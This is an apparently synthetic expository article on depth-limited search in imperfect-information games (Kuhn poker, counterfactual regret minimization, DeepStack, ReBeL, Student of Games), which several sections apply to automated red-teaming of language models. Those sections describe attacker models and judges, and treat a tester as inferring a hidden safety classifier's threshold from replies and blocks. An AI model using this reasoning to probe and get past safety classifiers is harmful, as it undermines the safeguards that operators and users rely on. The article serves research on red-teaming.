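# Depth-Limited Search in Imperfect-Information Games as a Model of Automated Red-Teaming

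## Hidden information in games and in red-teaming

In a game of imperfect information, such as poker, at least one player must act without knowing everything that has happened so far. In chess, both players see the whole board, and a program can choose a move by looking a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces this technique, called depth-limited search, back to the chess work of Turing and Shannon in 1950. For decades it worked only in games where nothing is hidden. DeepStack, a program that Schmid helped build, brought it to no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and beat professional players.

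Red-teaming a language model also involves hidden information. A tester tries to make the model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. A tester from outside the company sees the responses to their inputs, but not the safeguards that helped determine those responses.

### A three-card poker game

Real poker is far too large to analyse by hand, so Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut it down until he could work out every optimal strategy for both players. Each player puts one chip in the pot and draws one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The third card stays unseen. The first player passes or bets one more chip, and the hand then follows one of five courses. (To call is to match a bet. To fold is to give up the pot.)

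| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | fold | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

Game theorists write such a game as a tree, called an extensive-form game. A history is the sequence of everything that has happened up to some point, including the deal. The deal is a chance move, meaning that no player chooses it, and each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Betting can go five ways after each deal, so there are thirty complete plays, each ending in a payoff for each player. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the other loses.

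Suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces an opening bet. The opponent has either the 1 or the 3, but the second player cannot see which. Those two histories form an information set, which consists of all the game histories that a player cannot tell apart given what it has observed. The game has 24 histories at which a player must decide, and they pair off into the 12 information sets that Neller and Lanctot (2013) count in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. A strategy gives a probability to each available action at each of a player's information sets. The second player would like to call against the 1 and fold against the 3, but because both histories are in the same information set, it must call with the same probability in each.

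A spectator who sees the betting but no cards knows less than either player. The spectator's view corresponds to a public state, which is the set of all histories consistent with the players' shared observations. After an opening bet, the public state contains six histories, one for each deal, and each player has three information sets within it, one for each card. Older definitions give information sets only to the player whose turn it is. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) also defines them for the waiting player. Schmid explains that search requires this because a player about to move may have to reason about what its opponent could know.

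### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Suppose the second player never bets with a 1. If the first player holds the 2, passes, and then faces a bet, the second player must hold the 3. Calling loses two chips and folding loses one, so folding is part of the first player's best response, a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent strategy.

The second player can bluff by betting with the 1 a third of the time and with the 3 every time. When the first player holds the 2, a quarter of the bets they face then come from the 1 and the rest from the 3. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the first player does equally well either way.

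This bluffing rate belongs to the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Kuhn found that the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to bluff with the 1 one third of the time, call with the 2 one third of the time, and always bet or call with the 3. The first player has many equilibrium strategies. It can bet the 3 with any probability, as long as it bets the 1 a third as often and calls with the 2 with a probability equal to that of betting the 1 plus 1/3. In every equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

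A player's range is the set of probabilities with which its strategy brings it to each of its information sets in a public state. In the bluffing calculation, the second player's range after a pass and a bet is 1/3 for the 1, 0 for the 2 and 1 for the 3. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden possibilities a player considers. The first player, holding the 2, has a belief of 1/4 on the 1 and 3/4 on the 3. These numbers depend on the second player's strategy as well as the cards. If the second player never bluffed, the same bet would mean the 3 for certain. Schmid contrasts this with chess, where the best reply depends only on how the opponent will play from here on, while in poker it also depends on how the opponent has played up to now.

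In Kuhn poker, a second player who never bluffs but otherwise follows Kuhn's equilibrium strategy can be exploited. The best-responding first player folds the 2 to every bet, bets the 3, and gains an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, instead of losing 1/18 as they would in equilibrium play. The difference, 1/9 of a chip, is the exploitability of the second player's strategy, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against it than against an equilibrium strategy. A first player who kept to an equilibrium strategy would gain none of that 1/9, because the second player, when holding the 1, would lose the same amount on average whether they bluffed or passed.

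A program can instead play equilibrium strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantees that it will not lose on average to any opponent, provided it takes both seats equally often. The program usually has to randomise to achieve this. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while one who chooses among the three at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. The guarantee does not hold in general with three or more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

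### Computing an equilibrium

Larger games need an algorithm, and the most influential one is based on regret, which is how much better another action would have done than the one taken. Neller and Lanctot illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who shows rock against paper loses the dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. A rule called regret matching then picks the next move at random in proportion to the positive regrets, so the player chooses paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3, and rock with probability 0.

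Counterfactual regret minimization applies this rule separately at every information set while the program repeatedly plays both sides of the game. At each information set it stores a running total of regret for each action and a running sum of the strategies used there, weighted by how likely the player's own choices were to lead there. In each round it compares what an action would have earned with what the current strategy earns. It weights the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to that information set, assuming the player tries to reach it (hence "counterfactual"), and adds the result to the action's total. The new strategy is proportional to the positive totals, or uniform if there are none. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and proved that these local regrets add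 up to a bound on the regret of the whole strategy, and that average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Low regret for the first player means that no fixed strategy would have done much better against the mixture of strategies the second player used, which is the second player's average strategy. The same holds with the players swapped. Since one player's winnings are the other's losses, if both average regrets are below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, but the strategy of any single round, including the last, may keep swinging and need not approach it. Neller and Lanctot name this as the point people most often get wrong.

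*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) still describes regret matching as widely used, along with averages that give later rounds more weight.

In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to a simplified version of limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size. They grouped similar hands together, which reduced about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets to 5.73 × 10^7. Two billion rounds took just under 14 days on four processors and produced a strategy exploitable by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure applies only within the simplified game, and an opponent who could use distinctions erased by the grouping might win a good deal more. Measuring how much more requires calculating a best response in the full game, which conventionally means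 traversing the entire game tree, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has around 6 × 10^161 information sets by Schmid's count. No computer can store a table of regrets for all of them. A depth-limited program searches the next few moves when it reaches them, stops at a search frontier, and uses a value function, usually a trained neural network, to estimate what lies beyond. In poker, those estimates must account for players' beliefs about the hidden cards, which makes them harder to define than in chess.

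### What an outside tester sees

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) distinguishes between security and content-based red-teaming. Security testers look for weaknesses in the whole system around a model, including ordinary software faults such as broken access control. Content-based testers examine what the model writes and try to make it produce material it should not. Content-based red-teaming is closer to a card game because it is a sequence of moves and replies.

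People have done much of this work by hand. NVIDIA describes red-teaming as a manual, never malicious search for a system's limits, and says automation is often most useful for giving human testers ideas. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) make a case for automating more of it in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They argue that human teams are expensive and find a limited variety of attacks, and that labelling the results can traumatise the people who do it.

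In automated red-teaming, an attacker program, often a language model, proposes an input, and the target answers. A judge, the model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded, scores the answer, and the attacker can use the score to choose its next input. ADVERSA, a framework described by Ji and Shang, uses a fine-tuned attacker model with 70 billion parameters and scores the target's replies on a five-point scale, so that partial compliance counts as a separate result. Three judges score the replies, and the researchers measure how reliable the judges are. Reliability matters because a red-teaming score is an estimate that can be wrong, unlike the result of a poker hand, which the cards determine.

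Automated red-teaming does not guarantee varied attacks. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker trained against a fixed target. Of its attempts, 54.7% were about stealing and another 23.1% were about killing. To address this, they treat the dialogue as an extensive-form game and train both the attacker and the target.

The target is the language model under test together with its safeguards. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate model that typically scores how harmful a piece of text is. The system blocks text that scores above a threshold set by the operator. The classifier may check the input before the language model receives it, the reply before the user sees it, or both. A judge can be a classifier of much the same design, but the tester uses it only to score results, while the safety classifier is part of the target and changes what the tester gets back.

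The tester usually sees only a reply or a block, because the classifier runs on the operator's machines and the app or programming interface returns the output of the whole system. Operators have good reason to keep the classifier's score and threshold secret, since an attacker with both could work out how close an attempt came to passing. Services differ in how much they reveal, but users often can't tell which check produced a block, and a refusal that the language model wrote can look much like one that the classifier triggered.

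The tester is in a similar position to the player with the 2. It has a record of its inputs and the target's responses, but many different targets could have produced those responses, such as a permissive model behind a strict classifier or a cautious model with almost no classifier. Another input might succeed, or it might fail but still narrow down the possibilities.

A poker player knows the rules and which cards are in the deck, and faces an opponent who is trying to win. The tester, by contrast, has no list of possible classifiers with probabilities attached. The classifier may also just apply the same threshold to every input, in which case it isn't playing against the tester in any useful sense. It is therefore unclear whether such a tester can still be modelled as a player searching from its information set.

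## Why a position has no single value

A chess program gives each position where its search stops a single number, which estimates the result if both sides play well from there. The program then works back up the tree, taking the highest number on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. It can ignore how the players arrived at a position, and if its numbers were exact, looking one move ahead would be enough to play perfectly.

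Hidden information makes this procedure fail even in a game where each player moves only once. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a game called Rock-Paper-Scissors+.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors+

The rules are the usual ones, except that if either player chooses Scissors, the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2. These are the first player's payoffs:

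| First player | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose the second player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The first player then averages 2s − p with Rock, r − 2s with Paper and 2p − 2r with Scissors. Both players have the same options and payoffs, so neither can expect to come out ahead in equilibrium. None of the three averages can therefore be above zero, so 2s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ 2s, which means that r, p and 2s are equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the second player must choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. By symmetry, the first player must do the same.

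To search this game, a program treats it as a sequence. The first player chooses secretly, and the second player then chooses without seeing that move. A one-move search for the first player stops between the two choices, so its search frontier has three histories. In equilibrium the second player goes on to play 40/40/20, which makes each history worth exactly 0. The search now has to find the mixture with the best average of three zeros, and every mixture scores the same:

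| First player's mixture (Rock/Paper/Scissors) | Score using the zeros | Second player's best reply | Average result against that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | 0 | anything | 0 |
| 50/30/20 | 0 | Rock or Paper | −0.1 |
| one third each | 0 | Rock | −0.33 |
| always Rock | 0 | Paper | −1 |
| always Scissors | 0 | Rock | −2 |

The zeros are accurate if the second player sticks to 40/40/20, because any mixture the first player chooses then averages 0. But treating the second player's later play as fixed is a mistake. A second player who knows that the first always chooses Rock will switch to Paper, and then Rock is worth −1 to the first player and Scissors is worth +2.

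The last column of the table identifies the equilibrium, because it is 0 at 40/40/20 and negative everywhere else. But a value function that produced these values would need the first player's whole mixture as input.

This failure occurs only if the second player can adapt. A safety classifier that applies one threshold to every input does not adapt, and a later section compares it with a classifier that adjusts to the tester.

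### Values depend on earlier play

The same thing happens in Kuhn poker when the first player holds the 2, passes and then faces a bet. If the opponent bluffs with the 1 a third of the time, the first player loses 1 chip on average. If the opponent always bluffs with the 1, the bet is equally likely to come from the 1 or the 3, so calling breaks even and the position is worth 0. The first player sees the same card and the same betting in both cases.

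*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2023) calls this reliance on past strategies the backward dependence problem. The problem arises even without a conflict of interest. In the paper's smallest example, two partners win if they choose the same side of a coin, and the second chooses without seeing the first one's choice. If the first partner picks heads with probability p, the second's best chance of winning is the larger of p and 1 − p, which can't be calculated without knowing p.

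Including the players' beliefs in a position is one way to give it a well-defined value again. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee acts for them using the card they actually have. Everyone can then update the probability that each player holds each card. The two versions are strategically identical, but in the modified one both players have the same information. Its positions consist of the betting so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues call such a position a public belief state, and in a two-player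 zero-sum game it has a unique value.

The construction assumes that the players know each other's strategies. A real opponent doesn't reveal its strategy, so a program has to assume one and calculate the probabilities from it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out what this means for a neural network that evaluates Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player always passes with the 1 or the 2, and passes with the 3 two thirds of the time. After a pass, someone who has seen no cards should assign probability 3/8 to the 1, 3/8 to the 2 and 1/4 to the 3. The network needs those three probabilities as input, and three more for the second player. If its only input is the word "pass", it has no well-defined value to learn. If its input includes the player's actual card, its estimate depends on something the opponent can't take into account.

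Even with the right beliefs, the values of individual histories may not be unique. When the first player of Rock-Paper-Scissors+ plays 40/40/20, every reply is a best response. If the second player always replies with Rock, the histories after Rock, Paper and Scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2 to the first player. If the second player always replies with Paper, they are worth −1, 0 and 2. Both sets average 0 under the 40/40/20 mixture, so the public belief state has the same value in both cases, but a program could learn either set of history values.

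This is a problem for the second player too. Always choosing Rock is a best response to 40/40/20, but it loses a point per game to a first player who switches to Paper. Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game with announced strategies can translate into a maximally exploitable strategy for the original game. They avoid this by adding a small reward for randomness, which leaves only one equilibrium.

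### How much a value function needs to know

Kovařík and colleagues proved that the two players' ranges in a single public state are enough to compute optimal values there. Both players know which public state they are in, so once the ranges are fixed, their strategies in other public states don't affect those values. A value function therefore doesn't need to take as input everything both players might do before the search frontier, which would be an enormous input.

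They also proved that using less information can fail. After an opening bet in Kuhn poker, six deals are possible. A first player with the 1 can't tell whether the opponent has the 2 or the 3. An opponent with the 3 can't tell whether the first player has the 1 or the 2, and a first player with the 2 must allow for the opponent having the 1. Continuing this way links all six deals. How a player should act with one card depends on what the opponent does with several others, so changing the probability of one deal can affect the value of any other. The theorem covers any two histories in the same public state, provided the public state is the smallest set that keeps every information set whole. For any such pair, the game can continue beyond the frontier in some way that makes one history's value change when the other's probability is reduced to zero. A particular game may need less information.

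The output can be smaller if it has one value for each information set instead of each history. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands. Before any shared cards appear, a public state contains 2,652 information sets, compared with about 1.6 million histories.

Kovařík and colleagues also distinguish three grades of optimal value function, based on where the values must be correct. A value is correct at an information set if the player could not do better there by playing differently beyond the frontier. Each grade supports different algorithms, including information-set Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and pools the results for histories that a player can't tell apart, and fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far.

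| Grade | Where values must be correct | How to compute them | Algorithms it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Information sets that the current strategies sometimes reach | Fix the strategies before the frontier and solve the rest of the game | Information-set Monte Carlo tree search; calculating the value of the rest of the game |
| Counterfactual | Information sets that a player could reach by trying to, given the opponent's strategy | Correct the reachable values with best responses, or run counterfactual regret minimization beyond the frontier | Counterfactual regret minimization; best response; possibly fictitious play |
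| Universal | All information sets at the frontier | Add random moves to the strategies before the frontier, then gradually reduce their probability to zero | Minimax, the procedure used in chess; possibly others |

With reachable values, the solutions of the depth-limited game are exactly the equilibrium strategies of the full game, cut off at the frontier. Kovařík and colleagues at first thought the reachable grade would be enough, but those solutions are hard to find.

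In the counterexample, two players secretly choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, with a tiny bonus for two heads. Player 1 can then do nothing or give the opponent 1,000 points, and the frontier comes just before this decision. Doing nothing is obviously better, but a reachable value function has to assume this choice only in situations that the current strategies reach.

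Counterfactual regret minimization starts with both players choosing heads and tails equally often. The bonus then leads player 1 to always choose heads and player 2 to always choose tails. Player 1 would now do better with tails. But because player 1 never chooses tails under the current strategy, the value function can assign −999 to the position where both players choose tails, as though player 1 would then give away the 1,000 points. The algorithm therefore has player 1 keep choosing heads and lose a point every time.

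Counterfactual regret minimization compares the actions a player took with those they didn't take, so it needs correct values even for positions that the player's own strategy avoids. Counterfactual values provide these, and Kovařík and colleagues proved that using them makes the depth-limited algorithm's average strategy approach equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, for instance, if the first player always chooses Rock and the second always answers with Paper, a counterfactual value function must still give Scissors its true value of +2, while a reachable value function could give it any value.

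Minimax needs correct values even at positions that neither player's current strategy reaches, and universal values provide them. In chess, these are the ordinary minimax values. In games with hidden information, they depend on which random moves one adds, and Kovařík and colleagues concede that their choice of uniformly random moves is somewhat ad hoc.

### Solving each hidden state separately

Perfect Information Monte Carlo sampling is a shortcut that avoids putting beliefs into the value function. A program guesses the hidden cards, solves the resulting game as if everyone could see them, and repeats this for many guesses. It then plays the move with the best average result. This method has produced expert-level bridge and skat programs.

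*Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) shows how a program can overrate a move by solving each possible hidden state separately. In its example, there are two possible states, and the player can take a certain win or make a risky move that leads to a choice between A and B. A wins only in state 1, and B wins only in state 2. The program finds a win after the risky move in both states, so it rates that move as highly as the certain win. But the player doesn't know which state is real and has to make the same choice in both. If the states are equally likely, the risky move wins only half the time.

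This error is called strategy fusion, because the program combines plans that a player could follow only by knowing the hidden state. Sampling more states doesn't remove it. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a hand in which one side holds all the high spades except the queen. That side can win four spade tricks if it guesses correctly which opponent has the queen. Each sampled deal shows where the queen is, so the program counts four certain tricks, although the real chance of making them is 50%.

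Strategy fusion can also distort the opponent's play. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, let the first player of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors leave for a payoff of −0.6. Playing is worth 0, so leaving is a mistake. But the program solves the position after each move as if the second player had seen that move and could always choose the winning answer. Every move then appears to lose 1, so the program leaves. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the same calculation would value Rock at −1 and the other two moves at −2, so the program would always choose Rock. The one-move search with zeros failed for a different reason, as it treated the second player as never adapting.

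Sampling also has a problem called non-locality, which comes from ignoring what the other player knows. In another example from Long and colleagues, a player who knows the hidden state could win immediately in state 1. If that player does something else, the opponent should conclude that the game is in state 2. A program that keeps treating both states as possible fails to draw this conclusion and moves at random.

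*MAPLE* (2026) describes information-set Monte Carlo tree search as a response to strategy fusion, since it builds a single tree whose nodes are information sets. This doesn't guarantee strong play. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) compared a version that redealt the unseen cards before each trial with one that could see them. Against an expert program, their win rates were 26% and 85%, respectively. The gap is only an upper limit on what the hidden information is worth, because seeing the cards also eliminates strategy fusion.

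In some games the errors hardly matter. Long and colleagues found that about 15% of skat deals are still undecided with three tricks left to play. In those deals, sampling lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a solution from counterfactual regret minimization. Because so few deals are affected, the loss over a typical tournament of 180 deals is about 11 points, while luck and other variation produce a standard deviation of 778. Every play in skat reveals a card, so the players' uncertainty shrinks quickly, whereas poker bets reveal no cards directly. In artificial games, sampling did worst when a player's last few choices could still change the result.

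Strategy fusion would also affect a red-team tester, even if the safety classifier never changed. A tester that planned separately against each possible classifier would overestimate its chances, because it would be assuming it could choose the best input for each one. Replies and blocks may narrow down the possible classifiers, but probably less directly than a card played face up narrows down the possible hands.

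A program can sample hidden states without solving them as if they were visible. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that does this for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the types of each other's pieces. Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces and plays each one forward using the strategy it learned by playing against itself. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

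## Two ways to learn values at the search frontier

Search failed in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ because the values at the frontier stayed at zero whatever mixture the first player chose. Programs avoid this in two ways. Some give the value function both players' ranges, so that its estimates change with the strategies. Others store several values for each position, one for each of several strategies the opponent might use for the rest of the game, and let the opponent choose among them.

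Researchers developed both methods on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are then dealt face up: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each of these stages. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before they see their cards, and researchers usually give results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. As in the limit game, folding every hand loses 750 of these units, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable.

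### DeepStack

The poker program DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) computes a new strategy every time it has to act. It re-solves the game from the current public state by running counterfactual regret minimization on a tree of the next few moves. Before the flop and on the flop, the tree stops at the start of the next betting round, where a neural network supplies the values. From the turn onwards, DeepStack searches to the end of the hand. Looking only four actions ahead cuts the tree from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further, to about 10^7, which one consumer graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

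The network takes as input the size of the pot and both players' ranges. DeepStack first sorts hands into 1,000 clusters according to how they combine with the shared cards, so each range becomes a list of 1,000 probabilities. The network outputs a counterfactual value for every hand each player might hold, as a fraction of the pot. Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' average values should sum to zero. The raw outputs may not meet this condition, so a final step averages each player's values over that player's range and subtracts half the sum of the two averages from every value.

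A chess program evaluates a frontier position once, but DeepStack has to reevaluate it in every round of counterfactual regret minimization, because each round changes the strategies and therefore the ranges. It runs 1,000 rounds for each decision before the river. Evaluation takes especially long before the flop, since 22,100 flops could follow. For the first 980 rounds, DeepStack therefore uses an auxiliary network that estimates the average value over all possible flops. It evaluates every flop separately only in the last 20 rounds, which determine its strategy.

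To train the networks, Moravčík and colleagues generated random positions and solved them. They made each random range by splitting the hands into a weaker and a stronger half, dividing the probability between the halves at random, and repeating this within each half. Many of the resulting ranges would never arise between good players, but the network has to handle such ranges because counterfactual regret minimization can produce them before it reaches a solution.

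Solving ten million turn positions took more than 175 years of processor time, spread over 6,144 cores. The researchers then solved one million flop positions with a depth-limited search that used the finished turn network, which took half a year of graphics-processor time. The flop network therefore had less data, and it learned from another network's estimates, so it could inherit that network's errors. Its average error was 0.008 on the positions it trained on and 0.034 on new ones, compared with 0.016 and 0.026 for the turn network. These figures may overstate the real error, since a position can have several equilibria with different values, and the network may have learned the values of a different equilibrium from the one the solver found.

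Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error is less than ε and each search runs T rounds, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More rounds shrink the second term, but only a better network shrinks the first. The proof assumes that the search considers every legal action, so it doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, with its short list of bets.

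Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won an average of 492 units per hand. Luck has a large effect even over that many hands, so the researchers used a statistical method that removes much of it, which gave a win rate of 486 ± 40 (95% interval). Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and led the other by 70 ± 119. Only the top three players earned prize money, and Brown, Sandholm and Amos later pointed out that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game.

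A strategy can beat people and still be easy to exploit. Hold'em is too large to compute a best response, so Moravčík and colleagues used a program called local best response. It is given its opponent's action probabilities, uses them to work out the opponent's range, and picks the next action that would be best if nobody bet again. Its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. It won between 3,302 and 4,675 units per hand from three leading competition programs, which would have lost far less by folding every hand. It lost at least 350 units per hand to DeepStack under every setting tried, though a stronger search might still find weaknesses.

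### ReBeL

Random positions are an inefficient way to teach a network. In their 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues compare it to learning Go from boards with stones scattered at random. DeepStack coped by clustering hands and by choosing pot sizes and ranges with some knowledge of poker. Their own program, ReBeL, gets its training positions by playing against itself:

1. It starts from the current public belief state and searches to the end of the betting round, using the current network at the frontier.
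2. It averages the values that each hand had at the starting position over all the rounds of the search, and adds them to the training data.
3. It picks one of the rounds at random, uses that round's strategies to choose a frontier position, and starts again from there. One player makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the network also sees unusual positions.

Picking a random round matters because the network has to be accurate throughout the search, including before the strategies settle. Its estimates are worthless at first, but searches near the end of a hand reach the final payoffs without needing the network, so accurate values spread from there to earlier positions. Brown and colleagues proved that an idealised network that stores every value it has seen would have an error at most proportional to 1/√T at any position that can arise in play.

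ReBeL represents each hand separately instead of clustering hands. Its network takes 2,660 numbers: a probability for each of the 1,326 hands each player might hold, and eight numbers for the shared cards, the pot, the player to act and the player whose values it should return. It outputs one value for each of that player's 1,326 possible hands.

A public belief state has only one value for each player, but the search also needs a value for every hand to compute how the overall value would change if the ranges changed. Suppose a coin shows heads with probability 0.3. Player 1 sees it and player 2 guesses, winning a point from player 1 if right and losing one if wrong. Player 2 should guess tails, so heads is worth +1 to player 1 and tails is worth −1, for an average of −0.4. Raising the probability of heads by 0.01 raises the average by 0.02, which is 0.01 times the difference between the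 two values. Brown and colleagues proved that the same relationship holds in every two-player zero-sum game.

Brown and colleagues also changed which ranges are given to the network during a search. The strategies of individual rounds can keep swinging, so ReBeL calculates the frontier ranges from the average strategy so far. Its network therefore has to be accurate over a narrower set of inputs. This version beat Baby Tartanian8, the program that won the 2016 computer poker competition, by 9 ± 4. A version trained with identical settings but using each round's own ranges lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3. The faster variant of the averaging method that ReBeL uses has no proof of convergence, but it converged in every test they ran on a smaller form of hold'em.

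In that smaller game, where they could measure exploitability, ReBeL did about as well as 125 rounds of counterfactual regret minimization on the entire game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. Random training positions worked better for Kovařík and colleagues. In three games, their networks let a depth-limited search perform about as well as one that solved the positions beyond the frontier. So random positions can be enough in some games, but they were not enough for hold'em without clustered hands.

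In full hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot, another former competition winner, by 45 ± 5, and Dong Kim, a leading specialist in the two-player game, by 165 ± 69 over 7,500 hands. The margins for ReBeL are standard errors, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Generating the training data took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

The main limitation that Brown and colleagues identify is the size of the input, which grows with the number of information sets in a public state. Their example is Recon Chess, where players see little of each other's moves. The players share so little information that a single public state contains far too many information sets for this kind of network.

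### Student of Games

DeepStack and ReBeL search to a fixed depth. Student of Games (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with a small tree and extends it where play is most likely to go. It updates the strategies in the current tree by counterfactual regret minimization, simulates a line of play from the current position until play leaves the tree, adds the new position, and repeats. When choosing simulated moves, it gives equal weight to the strategy found so far and to a rule from the chess and Go program AlphaZero that favours moves which look promising or which the search has seldom tried. In games with hidden information, it adds the results of all the available moves at once, because a good strategy may have to mix several of them.

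This flexibility requires more network calls. Every round adds positions to the frontier, and every frontier position needs a new evaluation whenever the ranges change, so ten times as many rounds require about a hundred times as many calls. In chess and Go, one evaluation per position is enough, so the number of calls grows only tenfold. For hold'em, Student of Games expanded the tree only ten times per decision, with 100 rounds of strategy updates for each expansion.

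The program saves some of the positions at which its searches call the network, to use for training. A separate process solves these positions with new searches and trains the network on the results. The program also saves a small share of the positions at which the new searches call the network. Some training values come directly from the results of completed games.

Schmid and colleagues proved a more detailed version of DeepStack's error bound. After an initial search and D re-solving steps, exploitability is at most

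(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T)).

F is the largest number of public states at the frontier, and N is the largest number of information sets inside the tree. U is the largest possible difference in value between two strategies, and A is the largest number of actions at any information set. F multiplies the network's error, so a wider frontier can weaken the guarantee unless the network is accurate.

Schmid and colleagues also measure a network's error by how far its values are from those of some nearly optimal strategy, rather than from those of an exact equilibrium. In the coin game, if heads has probability 0.501, player 2's only best response is to guess heads, which gives values of −1 for heads and +1 for tails. At 0.499 the values swap. A network can't easily learn such a jump, and comparing it with the exact equilibrium would count a sensible estimate of 0 for both as badly wrong. But 0 and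 0 are the exact values if player 2 guesses at random, which lowers player 2's average payoff by only 0.002 points.

Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 over 3.1 million hands, though the paper describes the 3 as a 95% interval in one place and a standard error in another. It beat local best response by 434 ± 9. In Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a fugitive whose location they see only occasionally, it won 55% of its games against the strongest existing program. That program ran ten million simulations per search, compared with 400 for Student of Games.

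Student of Games was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. With 60,000 simulations each, it rated 172 Elo points lower at chess, which corresponds to scoring about 27% against AlphaZero. In Go, it won 2 of 400 games. Schmid and colleagues suspect it was weaker because it uses a search that also works with hidden information.

### Letting the opponent choose

The 2018 paper by Brown and colleagues, which introduced Rock-Paper-Scissors+, uses a value function that does not take ranges as input. At the frontier, the opponent makes one more decision, choosing a strategy from a continuation portfolio to follow for the rest of the game, while the searching player follows a fixed strategy. Each choice therefore gives every frontier position a definite value.

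In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the portfolio could consist of always playing Rock, always playing Paper and always playing Scissors. The search then has the whole payoff table and can find the 40/40/20 equilibrium.

The opponent must make the same choice at all positions it cannot tell apart. Otherwise strategy fusion would distort its play.

Leaving out an important strategy can make the search exploitable. If the portfolio contained only Rock and Paper, the search would choose Paper 80% of the time and Scissors 20%, with an estimated gain of 0.4 points per game. But a real opponent who chose Scissors would win 1.6 points per game on average.

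Proposition 1 in the paper states what a search needs to know to avoid such mistakes. It applies to two-player zero-sum games and assumes that player 1 has followed an equilibrium strategy, σ₁*, up to the point where the search begins. To calculate an equilibrium strategy for the part of the game between there and the frontier, it is enough to know:

- for each of player 2's information sets where the search begins, how much player 2 would get from a best response to σ₁*;
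- for each history at the frontier and each pure strategy player 2 could follow, how much player 1 would get by continuing with σ₁*. (A pure strategy is one that never randomises.)

The proof relies on a game in which player 1 must follow σ₁* beyond the frontier and player 2 can do anything. Player 1 cannot improve on σ₁* before the frontier in this game, because σ₁* already does as well as possible against an opponent who responds perfectly. The values of player 2's best responses act as limits that stop player 2 from gaining by changing its earlier play. A search from the start of the game doesn't need these limits.

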